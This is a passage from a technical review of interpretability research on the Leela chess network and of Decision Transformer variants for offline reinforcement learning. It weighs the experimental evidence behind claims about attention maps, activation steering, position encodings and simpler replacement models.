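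The same pattern can recur later in a line. In the group 11223, the fourth move captures the piece that made the third move, and the fifth move lands elsewhere. Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in this group but almost none in the group 11233, where the fifth move lands on the same square as the fourth. Cruz concludes that L12H12 responds to a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether the capture comes at the start of the line or two moves later.

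Probes could still predict the seventh move's target square, though with low accuracy. The paper calls this looking up to seven moves ahead, but it counts both players' moves, starting with the one about to be played, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, between which the network was roughly evenly split. Patching the first target square of one line raised the odds of the other, which would happen in any network that chooses between two moves. Patching the third target square often had the same effect. This is more informative because it shows that a future move in one line influences the choice between the two, as it would if the network were comparing them. Cruz leaves open whether the mechanism is planning or a sophisticated form of pattern matching. The results for L12H12 fit either account, since a head that links a capture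 on one square to a blow on another could be carrying out a step in a general procedure or applying a well-learned tactical rule.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that the network gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's output head to the values in a middle layer, to see what the answer would be if processing ended there. For Leela, they set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward layers to zero, kept the later normalisation steps, and used the policy head to convert the result into move probabilities.

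The policies they obtained this way can play chess, and they improve with depth. Their strength in a tournament rose from 351 Elo before the first layer to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 14 is the last. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.)

One puzzle that the network solves is nearly a mirror image of the knight sacrifice above. Black gives up a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. Before the first layer, queen moves are the most likely, and the first few layers favour captures. The knight move first becomes the most likely after layer 6, at 26.7%. A losing queen check leads after layer 9, at 49.0%, and the rook move, played one turn too early, leads after layer 12, at 51.7%. The knight move leads again after layer 13, at 49.2%, and ends at 87.5%.

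In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first after some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention sublayer, when only one feed-forward layer remains. Luck in an early layer can't explain these cases, though it may well explain some of the others. With so many layers, one of them might rank the correct move first by chance, and the early layers generally favor captures, which are the correct move in 77.9% of the forgotten puzzles.

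The look-ahead also still works on the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In one mate in two, it reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network would not have played that move anyway, but information from the future square was still raising its probability. The probe found the third move's target square in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones.

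Look-ahead through L12H12 did not always explain why the correct move ranked first. Cutting the attention weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of the forgotten puzzles where patching had confirmed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13.

### Steering against safe play

The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of them. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause is a learned preference for safe play, which helps in ordinary games but not in these puzzles.

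To measure such preferences, they borrowed hand-written formulas for king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each layer they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m),

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m and Δc(m) is the change in, say, king safety that the move brings about. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 40, the result is 14 − 12 = 2. The early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and making threats. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

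They then shifted the values after layer 13 in a direction that weakens this caution. The most effective shift reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 519 it had failed before and fail 129 it had solved before, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Shifts in random directions had much less effect. The recovery rates reported for this set imply that about 450 of its puzzles were forgotten, roughly four in ten of those the network originally failed.

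This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that the preference overrides a solution the network has already found, because the shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. A general push towards aggressive moves would help in both groups, since the answer to a puzzle is often a sacrifice or a check. The gain on puzzles does not imply a gain in whole games, where caution is usually right.

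When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the right answer, so the training objective did not cause the forgetting. The researchers think such positions most likely never occurred in training. The value head also rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles.

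For anyone who relies on attention maps, the forgotten puzzles are a more serious problem than a large weight that carries little information. In these puzzles, an attention weight can carry information about a winning line, and an intervention can confirm that it matters, yet the network still plays another move. In most of them, the correct move loses its lead in the last feed-forward layer, which has no attention weights and so does not appear on attention maps. An analyst can infer from L12H12's map that information about the mating square probably reached g6, but not whether the network will play the knight there.

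A head's importance can also change with the input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a related network that imitates human players and takes their rating as an input. Litman removed each of its 128 heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and used the effects on a move's score to calculate the average depth of the heads that mattered. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, this depth increased by 0.88 layers from the lowest rating to the highest, although the network's weights stayed the same. Even for blunders, it increased by 0.2 to 0.3 layers.

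### Position encoding and its savings

Leela's developers also changed how the transformer represents the positions of squares, and they report that this lets a smaller network play as well as a larger one. The usual position encodings for text and images often weaken the link between tokens that are far apart. This can be wrong for chess, where a bishop can move between the opposite corners a1 and h8 in one move.

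The studied network uses a module called smolgen. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, present essentially the same design as Geometric Attention Bias (GAB). It compresses all 64 tokens into one short vector, expands that into a vector for each head, and uses a matrix shared by the whole network to produce a number b for every pair of squares. The score of square j for square i becomes

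q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij,

where q and k are the usual query and key. Since b depends on the whole board, a head can link distant squares strongly in an open position and weakly in one where pawns block the way. In Maia-3, the b values for a given square were much more alike from one position to another (an average correlation of 0.77) than the query-key scores were (0.23). A map that resembles a knight's moves may therefore owe its shape mostly to the geometry of the board.

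Some of the savings reported for these networks have other causes. Monroe and Chalmers, who used a different position encoding, matched the puzzle score of a 270-million-parameter DeepMind transformer with about 30 times less computation per move. Most of that saving comes from running the network fewer times. The DeepMind agent evaluates the position after every legal move, which Monroe and Chalmers count as 20 passes, while their own agent picks a move in one. A single pass takes about 21 billion operations for the DeepMind agent and 13 billion for theirs, a factor of 1.7.

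Monroe and colleagues better isolated the effect of the encoding by training four small networks on the same Leela games for the same number of steps. The absolute encoding in the table gives each square its own learned vector. The relative encoding adds a learned number to each attention score, and that number depends only on the horizontal and vertical distance between the two squares.

| Position encoding | Parameters | Operations per position | Elo (±18) |
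|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 million | 210 million | 0 |
| Relative | 3.67 million | 210 million | +40 |
| GAB, smaller network | 2.51 million | 131 million | −4 |
| GAB, larger network | 4.01 million | 228 million | +83 |

The smaller GAB network matches the absolute encoding with 38% less computation and 32% fewer parameters. The computation needed for training should fall by a similar proportion, excluding what was used to generate the games, which came from the searches of a network with 100 million parameters. The four networks are much smaller than the one that plays in tournaments, so the reduction could differ at full size. The reduction was almost the same in a second comparison, on predicting human moves, where a GAB network needed 164 million operations per position to reach 54.8% accuracy and one with the absolute encoding needed 268 million to reach 54.7%.

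## Removing return tokens and long-range attention from the Decision Transformer

Several groups have plotted the Decision Transformer's attention maps on simulated walking robots and concluded that much of the attention goes to tokens the agent doesn't need, although the model's long memory looked like one of its strengths when it appeared in 2021. The groups built versions without those tokens, which need less compute and score higher, in one case by 31 points on a scale where an expert scores 100. But a control experiment by one of the groups casts doubt on the explanation they drew from the maps.

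### The results of 2021

Chen and colleagues tested their agent on D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes. Much of it comes from three simulated robots that earn rewards mainly by moving forward: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker and the halfcheetah, which has a front and a back leg. For each robot, the "medium" recordings come from a single policy about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" recordings come from an agent training up to that level, and "medium-expert" combines medium and expert recordings.

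The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over these nine sets, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), then the leading value-based method, and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which matched the versions of the recordings, instead listed CQL slightly ahead, at 77.6 to the Decision Transformer's 76.4. On halfcheetah-medium, the Decision Transformer originally scored 42.6, no better than plain cloning at 43.1.

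The evidence that a long memory helps came mainly from Atari, where a score of 100 matches a professional player's. With a window of one step instead of 30 or 50, the agent's score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong, even though each observation already combined several frames. Chen and colleagues suggested that earlier steps help the network identify which of the many policies in the recordings was playing.

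In another task, Key-to-Door, the agent gets a reward for reaching a door in the third room only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. A modified network that also predicted the return attended strongly to the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door. This attention makes sense for predicting the return, since the door gives no reward without the key. It is weaker evidence about how the network chooses actions, because an agent with a target return of 1 can learn to pick up the key while it is still in the first room, without needing memory.

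### Scattered attention on walking robots

The maps from the walking robots looked quite different. Kim and colleagues plotted the first layer's attention weights for an agent trained on hopper-medium with a window of 20 steps (59 tokens, since the last action is still missing). The weights filled nearly the whole triangle that the causal mask leaves open. The newest state token attended to all 20 steps, but less to the return tokens than to the others.

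Long-range attention looks wasteful for a simulated robot. The state describes the robot's posture and speed, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, a condition called the Markov property. The best action therefore also depends only on the current state.

Kim and colleagues then removed the queries and keys and trained the attention weights directly, using the same weights for every input. Most of the weight then fell on closely neighbouring tokens, and the agent scored far higher. They concluded that the scatter comes from computing the weights from queries and keys. *Less is More* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the scatter to inconsistencies between the distributions of states, actions and rewards.

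The experiment changed two things at once by making the weights both more local and independent of the input. Other results in the same paper suggest that the scatter did little harm. When Kim and colleagues cut the Decision Transformer's window from 20 steps to 2, which forces its attention to stay local, its average on the medium and medium-replay sets fell from 77.0 to 72.5 for the hopper and from 73.4 to 71.6 for the walker. If distant tokens were only a distraction, removing them should have helped. For the halfcheetah, they removed the attention module entirely and the score fell only from 39.8 to 39.5, so a halfcheetah attention map shows weights that hardly affect the score. They also cite a 2023 study by Lawson and Qureshi, in which attention parameters from one robot worked almost as well in another.

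The argument from the Markov property also has a gap, because it concerns the best action, while the network learns to predict the recorded one. The medium-replay data come from a policy that kept changing, so earlier steps can help identify which version of the policy was acting, as Chen and colleagues suggested for Atari. The argument is stronger for the medium datasets, which each come from one fixed policy.

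### Short filters in place of attention

Decision ConvFormer, the design that Kim and colleagues based on these maps, keeps the rest of the transformer but replaces attention with convolution. Each number in a token's vector becomes a weighted sum of the same number in that token and the five before it:

C[p, q] = w_q[0]·X[p, q] + w_q[1]·X[p−1, q] + … + w_q[5]·X[p−5, q].

Here p is the token's position in the sequence and q is the position within its vector. The network learns separate weights w for return, state and action tokens, which do not depend on the input. Six tokens cover two time steps. Each layer reaches five tokens further back, so the three layers used for the robots can together draw on 16 tokens, or a little over five time steps.

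ConvFormer raised the hopper-medium score from 68.4 to 92.5, but the halfcheetah-medium score only from 42.6 to 43.0. The average over the nine datasets rose from 76.4 to 82.2. On eight Atari games, the average rose from 62.2 to 86.2, and a hybrid with attention in the last layer reached 94.7. Nearly all of the hybrid's advantage comes from Breakout. Over the other seven games, the hybrid averaged 48.8 and the filter-only version 48.1.

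The large gain on hopper-medium depends on the size of the network. With vectors of 128 numbers, the Decision Transformer scored 63.1 and ConvFormer 69.7. With vectors of 256, which Kim and colleagues chose for this dataset, the scores were 68.4 and 92.5. They also tried six target returns for each agent, some up to 20 times the usual one, and reported the best result. Choosing a target this way requires running the agent in the environment, which someone with only recordings could not do.

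ConvFormer's filters have about 8,000 parameters, compared with 198,000 for attention, but a training epoch on the robot tasks took only 7% less time (396 seconds instead of 426). On Atari it took 75% less, probably largely because ConvFormer used a window of 8 steps, while the Decision Transformer used 30 or 50.

Kim and colleagues also replaced some of the inputs with zeros on hopper-medium. The Decision Transformer's performance fell slightly whichever type of token they removed. Removing actions did not hurt ConvFormer, but removing either returns or earlier states lowered its performance by more than 40%. They concluded that ConvFormer had learned which inputs matter. However, the drop without earlier states fits poorly with the idea that the current state is enough, since the current state was still available. Zeros are also unfamiliar inputs, and replacing the return with zero may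 set the target return to zero.

Short filters are a poor fit for tasks that need a long memory, and Kim and colleagues name partial observability as a limitation. *Long-Short Decision Transformer* (Wang, Karanasou and colleagues, 2025) reports that ConvFormer falls short in Maze2d, a navigation task, and combines short filters with long-range attention. *Decision Mixer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lets the network select which tokens to use. Unlike ConvFormer, *Decision Titan* (2026) adds a long-term memory. *Unveiling Markov heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit in pretrained language models, where attention to the most recent token works well only in short-term environments.

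### Why past returns may be redundant

The Decoupled Decision Transformer keeps attention but removes the return tokens from the sequence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) argue for this in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*. If an agent has a target of 10 and earns 3 and then 2, its return tokens are 10, 7 and 5. The 5 is what it still has to earn. The other two tokens add only the differences, 3 and 2, which are rewards it has already received. In general, the returns from step t−k+1 to step t contain the same information as the latest return R̂_t and the rewards in between.

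The next step is to show that those rewards are not needed. An agent that can't observe everything can maintain a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state, and update it after every action and observation. In the standard definition of partial observability, rewards play no part in that update. If the network already has the observations and actions, the policy can therefore be reduced to

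π(a_t | R̂_t, recent observations and actions).

The argument fails if a reward reveals something that the observations and actions do not. In a T-maze, for example, the clue could be a small reward in the first cell instead of a visible sign. The difference between two successive return tokens would reveal that clue, but the latest token would not unless the starting target were also known. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add a practical one. Two states can look almost identical but bring very different rewards, and past rewards may then help the network learn to distinguish them. They would include such rewards in the observation rather than give them separate tokens. Their design also doesn't suit goals that an outside source changes for reasons the agent can't observe, since past goals might then help predict the source's goals.

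### Adaptive layer normalisation and a revealing control

With no return tokens in the sequence, the Decoupled Decision Transformer needs another way to use the target. It applies the latest return after the transformer has processed the states and actions, by adaptive layer normalisation (adaLN). Ordinary layer normalisation, after rescaling a vector, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In the adaptive version, the scale γ and the shift β depend on a condition z, here the return:

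adaLN(x, z) = γ(z) ⊙ (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β(z).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the numbers in x, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Suppose training has produced γ = 1 + 0.4z and β = 0.2z for one element of the vector. A normalised value of 0.5 then stays at 0.5 when the return z is 0 and becomes 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.2 = 0.9 when z is 1. A small prediction network turns the adjusted vector into an action.

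Wang and colleagues compared attention maps averaged over the first thousand steps of play. The Decision Transformer's weights were again scattered for both the hopper and the halfcheetah, while the new agent's weights lay closer to the diagonal. Wang and colleagues inferred that old return tokens interfere with attention and that removing them lets the network focus on the recent past.

This can be checked against their control, an ordinary Decision Transformer in which they masked every return token except the latest. The masking removes the redundant information without adding adaLN.

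| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Old returns masked | Decoupled Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Walker, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
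| Walker, medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| Average | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Masking the old returns raised the average score by 0.4 points out of a total gain of 7.7, and the hopper-medium score by 0.8 out of 31.1. Removing redundant tokens therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The halfcheetah results also count against the visual explanation. The halfcheetah's attention map became tidier too, but its score rose by only 0.5 on the medium recordings and 1.6 on medium-replay, although it rose by 6.1 on medium-expert.

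Wang and colleagues conclude from the control that adaLN is a more effective way to apply the return. This seems right, but to fully separate the effect of adding adaLN from that of removing the old return tokens, they would also need an agent that has adaLN and keeps all those tokens. If that agent scored about 99 on hopper-medium, removing the tokens would save computation without improving performance. The form of adaLN clearly matters, since replacing its single linear layer with two layers lowered the hopper-medium score from 99.4 to 90.3.

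All three agents scored 0.93 on the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the design works in random games with rare rewards. However, the test provides little evidence about whether return tokens are redundant, because the only reward comes when the player creates a 128 tile, and every return token is the same number until then.

### SlimDT and the cost of a return token

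The same group generalises the idea with SlimDT, presented in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026). They argue that a return is a single number, so it shouldn't take as much computation as a full description of the robot. SlimDT merges the returns into the state vectors, either before or after the transformer, so each time step has two tokens instead of three.

On the walking robots, the best version applied adaLN after the transformer, much as the Decoupled Decision Transformer does. All nine scores and their standard errors are identical to those in the January paper, although one paper reports four training runs per task and the other reports five. SlimDT's table and the earlier one should therefore count as one set of results, not as a result and its replication.

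The target return may also help explain SlimDT's large gain on hopper-medium. The listed settings give both SlimDT and its Decision Transformer baseline a target of 7,200, twice what Chen and colleagues used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a target far above the recorded returns requires the network to extrapolate, and training does not determine what it will do then. With a single linear layer, a larger return keeps pushing the vector in the same direction, which may happen to suit the hopper. ConvFormer, the other design with a large gain on hopper-medium, also handled targets above the recorded returns better than the Decision Transformer did in tests by Kim and colleagues.

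Past rewards do seem to matter in Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand has to twirl a pen, use a hammer or open a door. A small change in the hand's position can cause a large change in reward. AdaLN didn't work well on these tasks. Wang and colleagues got better results by merging states and returns through a separate attention step that covers the whole window, and they attribute the improvement to the information in the sequence of past rewards.

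SlimDT's reported average score on six Adroit datasets is 53.1, compared with 32.2 for the Decision Transformer and 52.5 for ConvFormer. But SlimDT's average uses the best score from eight versions of the model on each dataset. The best single version averaged 48.3, still far above the Decision Transformer but below ConvFormer.

The paper also states that SlimDT's theoretical inference time is 4/9 of the Decision Transformer's. A window of k steps contains 3k tokens with the returns and 2k without them, so the number of attention scores falls from 9k² to 4k². That counts only the part of the computation that grows with the square of the sequence length. For n tokens with vectors of length d, a standard transformer layer needs about

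12nd² + 2n²d

multiplications. The first term covers the query, key, value and output matrices (4nd²) and a feed-forward layer four times as wide as the vectors (8nd²). The second covers the attention scores and the weighted sums. SlimDT uses d = 128 and k = 20, so n falls from 60 to 40:

| Multiplications per layer | 60 tokens | 40 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices and feed-forward layer | 11.80 million | 7.86 million | 0.67 |
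| Attention scores and weighted sums | 0.92 million | 0.41 million | 0.44 |
| Total | 12.72 million | 8.27 million | 0.65 |

The saving is therefore about 35% rather than 56%, before counting the computation needed to merge the returns. At this size, the quadratic part makes up only 7% of the original computation. It would equal the other part at 768 tokens, or 256 time steps, and even then the saving would be only about 44%. The small quadratic share also helps explain why ConvFormer, which removes attention altogether, trained only 7% faster on the robots. None of these designs reduces the number of recorded episodes the agent needs.

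### Planners that attend far ahead

Attention to distant steps looks much more useful in diffusion planners. A diffusion planner starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in several passes until they form a plan, here a sequence of future states. Lu, Han and colleagues trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to compare design choices in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025). Most earlier planners for these tasks used a U-Net, a convolutional network that mainly combines neighbouring steps. A transformer did better than a U-Net of similar size in eight of nine tasks.

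One of the environments was Franka Kitchen, in which a robot arm has to complete a series of household tasks. The first layer of the planner paid more attention to distant steps in the plan than to nearby ones. Lu and colleagues drew attention maps for two planners, one that plans every step and one that plans every fourth step. The every-step planner attended to positions about 25 steps away. The other attended to positions about 6 places away in its plan, which correspond to 24 steps of real movement. These intervals are nearly the same, which would be surprising if the pattern were an accident of training.

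In other tasks the maps contained diagonal stripes, where each step attends to the step a fixed distance before it, and vertical lines, where many steps attend to the same key moment. Lu and colleagues did not block any of this attention, and they do not settle why the transformer beats the U-Net. The transformer's better results are only indirect evidence that long-range attention matters, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

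The planners' advantage also depended on the task. They did best in the kitchen and in mazes, where the agent has to reach precise goals. On the walking robots, a diffusion model that generates only the next action outperformed all the planners. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the simple objective of running faster, which requires little looking ahead. These results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' view that distant steps matter less for walking, but they don't justify removing long-range attention from agents in general.

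### Whether agents follow the target

An agent can score highly without using the target return it is given. The actual return has to match the target if someone wants, for example, a video game opponent of moderate skill or a robot that walks slowly. Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that target and actual returns were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly for the halfcheetah and the walker. Later tests gave less encouraging results.

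In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a Decision Transformer on recordings of a simulated ant. The return-to-go ended far below zero for every target, so the ant had earned much more than requested. The attention map showed little weight on the return tokens, which Kim and colleagues had noticed earlier. The Decoupled Decision Transformer removes past returns for this reason, but Tanaka and colleagues kept them and made the model rely on them more.

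Their network processes returns in a separate attention step, where the weights sum to 1 over the returns alone, so states and actions can't take weight away from them. A second component rescales and shifts each normalised state or action vector according to the return at the same step, which is equivalent to adaptive layer normalisation. Together, the two components reduced the gap between target and actual return by 54.9% on the robots and 34.4% on Atari, and each helped by itself. The two designs treat past returns differently, but both give the current return a direct route to the action. Along with the masking control, this makes the direct route a more likely source of the improvements than the number of return tokens.

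Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compared several agents by setting targets across the benchmark's whole range and running 30 episodes for each target. The root mean squared error between target and achieved scores, averaged over the nine robot datasets, was 21.4 for the Decision Transformer, 17.9 for ConvFormer and 18.6 for the design of Tanaka and colleagues.

On halfcheetah-medium, the Decision Transformer's error was 29.2, barely better than that of an agent that ignored the target and always scored 42.6. With targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, that agent's error would be √(100²/12 + 7.4²) ≈ 29.8, where the first term is the variance of the targets and 7.4 is the distance from 42.6 to their average of 50. ConvFormer's error of 28.9 was no better in practice, so its modest gain on this dataset did not come with any real control over the robot's performance.

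Part of the error is unavoidable. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) notes that not every target is attainable from a given state. The paper therefore compares the target with the expected return of the chosen action, which also prevents luck in a single episode from counting as a mistake.

Yang and Zhang's own agent, Q-Align DT, also learns a value function. During training, they change the target slightly and check whether the value of the predicted action moves in the same direction. If raising the target lowers the value from 50 to 46, the loss includes a penalty of 4, but if the value rises to 53, there is no penalty. This reduced the average error to 9.0, and to 12.4 on halfcheetah-medium, where the agent's best score also rose to 65.3. Removing the network's small convolution before attention left the best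 scores almost unchanged but raised the error on the medium datasets from 9.2 to 14.2, so short filters can make an agent more responsive to its target without improving its performance.

The agent could also run at a requested speed, a task it had not trained on, when Yang and Zhang converted the speed into a target return. It averaged −142, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer and −39 for an agent that had trained on the speed task and received short expert demonstrations. The method requires training a second network, whereas Chen and colleagues had listed not needing a value function as an advantage of the Decision Transformer.

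## Replacing the Decision Transformer with simpler models

Decision ConvFormer removed attention but kept the rest of the transformer. Other groups replaced the whole network with an older, simpler one. On robot tasks where the agent can observe everything it needs, a plain network trained only on the best recordings does about as well as the Decision Transformer and trains in roughly a third of the time. The evidence is much weaker for images, and for tasks that need memory it suggests that the plain network does worse.

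### An LSTM in place of GPT-2

The Decision Transformer uses the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaces this architecture with an LSTM. Their Decision LSTM receives the same returns, states and actions and learns from the same recordings. It has no attention mask or position encodings, because an LSTM reads its input in order.

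They tested both agents on pendulums that the agent has to keep upright, in some tasks after swinging them up first. The hardest was the Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm. They used a simulated one and a real one. Some of the recordings came from expert controllers and others from agents still in training. The table gives the results for the expert recordings.

| Task | Average return in the recordings | Decision Transformer | Decision LSTM | Behaviour cloning |
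|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo pendulum, balancing | 1,000 | 455 | 985 | 62 |
| OpenAI pendulum, swing-up | −208 | −761 | −253 | −236 |
| Simulated Furuta, balancing | 5.95 | 0.46 | 5.93 | 1.82 |
| Simulated Furuta, swing-up | 2.93 | 0.74 | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Real Furuta, balancing | 5.95 | 0.38 | 5.98 | 5.96 |
| Real Furuta, swing-up | 2.93 | 0.38 | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The Decision Transformer also took about twice as long as the LSTM to choose an action, but both stayed within the real pendulum's 4-millisecond limit.

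Siebenborn and colleagues suggest that the Decision Transformer's strength comes from treating control as sequence prediction, not from the transformer. The table shows that an LSTM can replace the transformer, but it is weaker evidence against transformers. The cloned policy balanced the real pendulum using only the current state, so a transformer that ignored its history could have done so too. The transformer may have failed because of the default settings, which the team took from the original code, or because of the position encodings, which only the transformer had. Changing the target return had no effect on either agent. Almost every episode in the balancing recordings had the same return, so the agents could learn little about what a different target would mean.

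### Cloning, value learning and return targets

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a much broader comparison with behaviour cloning and conservative Q-learning (CQL), both of which used plain feed-forward networks. CQL learns the value Q of each action partly from its own estimate for the next step. Offline, it can overrate actions that nobody tried, so it adds a penalty,

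log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a),

where a is the recorded action and the sum covers all possible actions a′. With two actions, a recorded one valued at 2 and an untried one at 3, the penalty is 1.31. If the untried action's value falls to 0, the penalty is only 0.13.

The tests included D4RL's three walking robots and Robomimic, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. To make rewards sparse for the walking robots, Bhargava and colleagues moved each episode's whole return to its last step, leaving the states and actions unchanged.

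| Recordings | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, dense rewards | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Walking robots, sparse rewards | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated, dense rewards | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated, sparse rewards | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, one skilled human | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Robot arm, humans of mixed skill | 72.2 | 26.5 | 79.6 |

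Sparse rewards halved CQL's score on the walking robots, probably because CQL has to pass value back one step at a time from the end of the episode. The Decision Transformer's score barely dropped, because it receives the return-to-go at every step. Behavior cloning scored highest on the human recordings.

With dense rewards, CQL reached its highest score with roughly the best 5% of the walking-robot data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse episodes sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the Decision Transformer's. With sparse rewards, the Decision Transformer needed less data than CQL.

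CQL did better in mazes, scoring 49.6 to the Decision Transformer's 27.9 in Maze2D with dense rewards. Its value function can combine a recording that leads from A to B with one from B to C to find a route from A to C, whereas the Decision Transformer's only measure of success is how each whole episode turned out. CQL also did better on a humanoid robot, and its performance dropped less when the experimenters added strong noise to the actions of agents trained on mixed-quality data.

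### Where a longer history helped

Bhargava and colleagues also varied how many past steps the Decision Transformer receives. On Atari, the average score over four games was highest with 64 steps. On the walking robots, using more than one step did not help, and performance declined at longer lengths, which they attribute to overfitting. Kim and colleagues had found that performance dropped slightly when they cut the window to two steps, so the exact effect is uncertain, but neither result suggests that walking depends much on a long history.

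For the robot arm, Bhargava and colleagues set the window to a single step, so their best results against CQL and cloning came from an agent with no memory. To find out what helped, they trained a transformer with the same one-step window but no return token. In a separate set of runs, averaged over the two machine-generated tasks with sparse rewards, it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 65% for the feed-forward clone and 94% for the full Decision Transformer. Adding the return token raised the success rate by about 31 percentage points, while replacing the feed-forward network with a transformer did not improve it.

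### Cloning only the best episodes

If the return token mainly tells the network which episodes went well, deleting the other episodes could replace it. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) tests this approach, called filtered behaviour cloning. The method keeps only the successful episodes in tasks where episodes either succeed or fail, and the 10% of episodes with the highest returns in the walking-robot tasks. A feed-forward network then learns to copy the actions in those episodes.

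In Lift, where the arm has to pick up a cube, 244 of the 1,500 recorded episodes succeed. Suppose that every episode reaches the same position around the cube, and that the arm closes its gripper there in 220 of the successes and 200 of the 1,256 failures. Ordinary cloning learns to close the gripper with a probability of 420/1,500, or 28%. After filtering, the probability is 220/244, or 90%. A Decision Transformer with a one-step window and a target of success would learn the same 90%, because it estimates

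P(action | state, success),

which is exactly what remains in the filtered data.

Omori and colleagues compared the two methods on sparse rewards, closely following the set-up of Bhargava's team. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered episodes.

| Agent | Lift | Can | Walking robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46% | 45% | 38.7 |
| CQL | 60% | 0% | 40.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 92% | 79% | 75.4 |
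| Decision Transformer, filtered data | 93% | 89% | 72.9 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 94% | 84% | 78.2 |

I read the results for filtered cloning and the Decision Transformer as a tie. Filtered cloning scored higher on seven of the nine walking datasets, but most of its lead in the average comes from one of them, hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 93.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 71.6. Bhargava and colleagues had measured 82.2 for the Decision Transformer on that dataset. Without it, the averages are 76.3 for filtered cloning and 75.9 for the Decision Transformer. On Can, a task of sorting objects into containers, the Decision Transformer scored 83% and 93% in their two sets of runs, compared with 84% for filtered cloning.

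When two methods perform equally well, the one that needs less computation is still preferable. The Decision Transformer had about a million parameters, twice as many as the feed-forward network, and took about three times as long to train. Filtered cloning also trained on only 10% to 18% of the episodes. This reduces computation but not the amount of data that must be collected, since failed episodes have to be recorded before they can be discarded.

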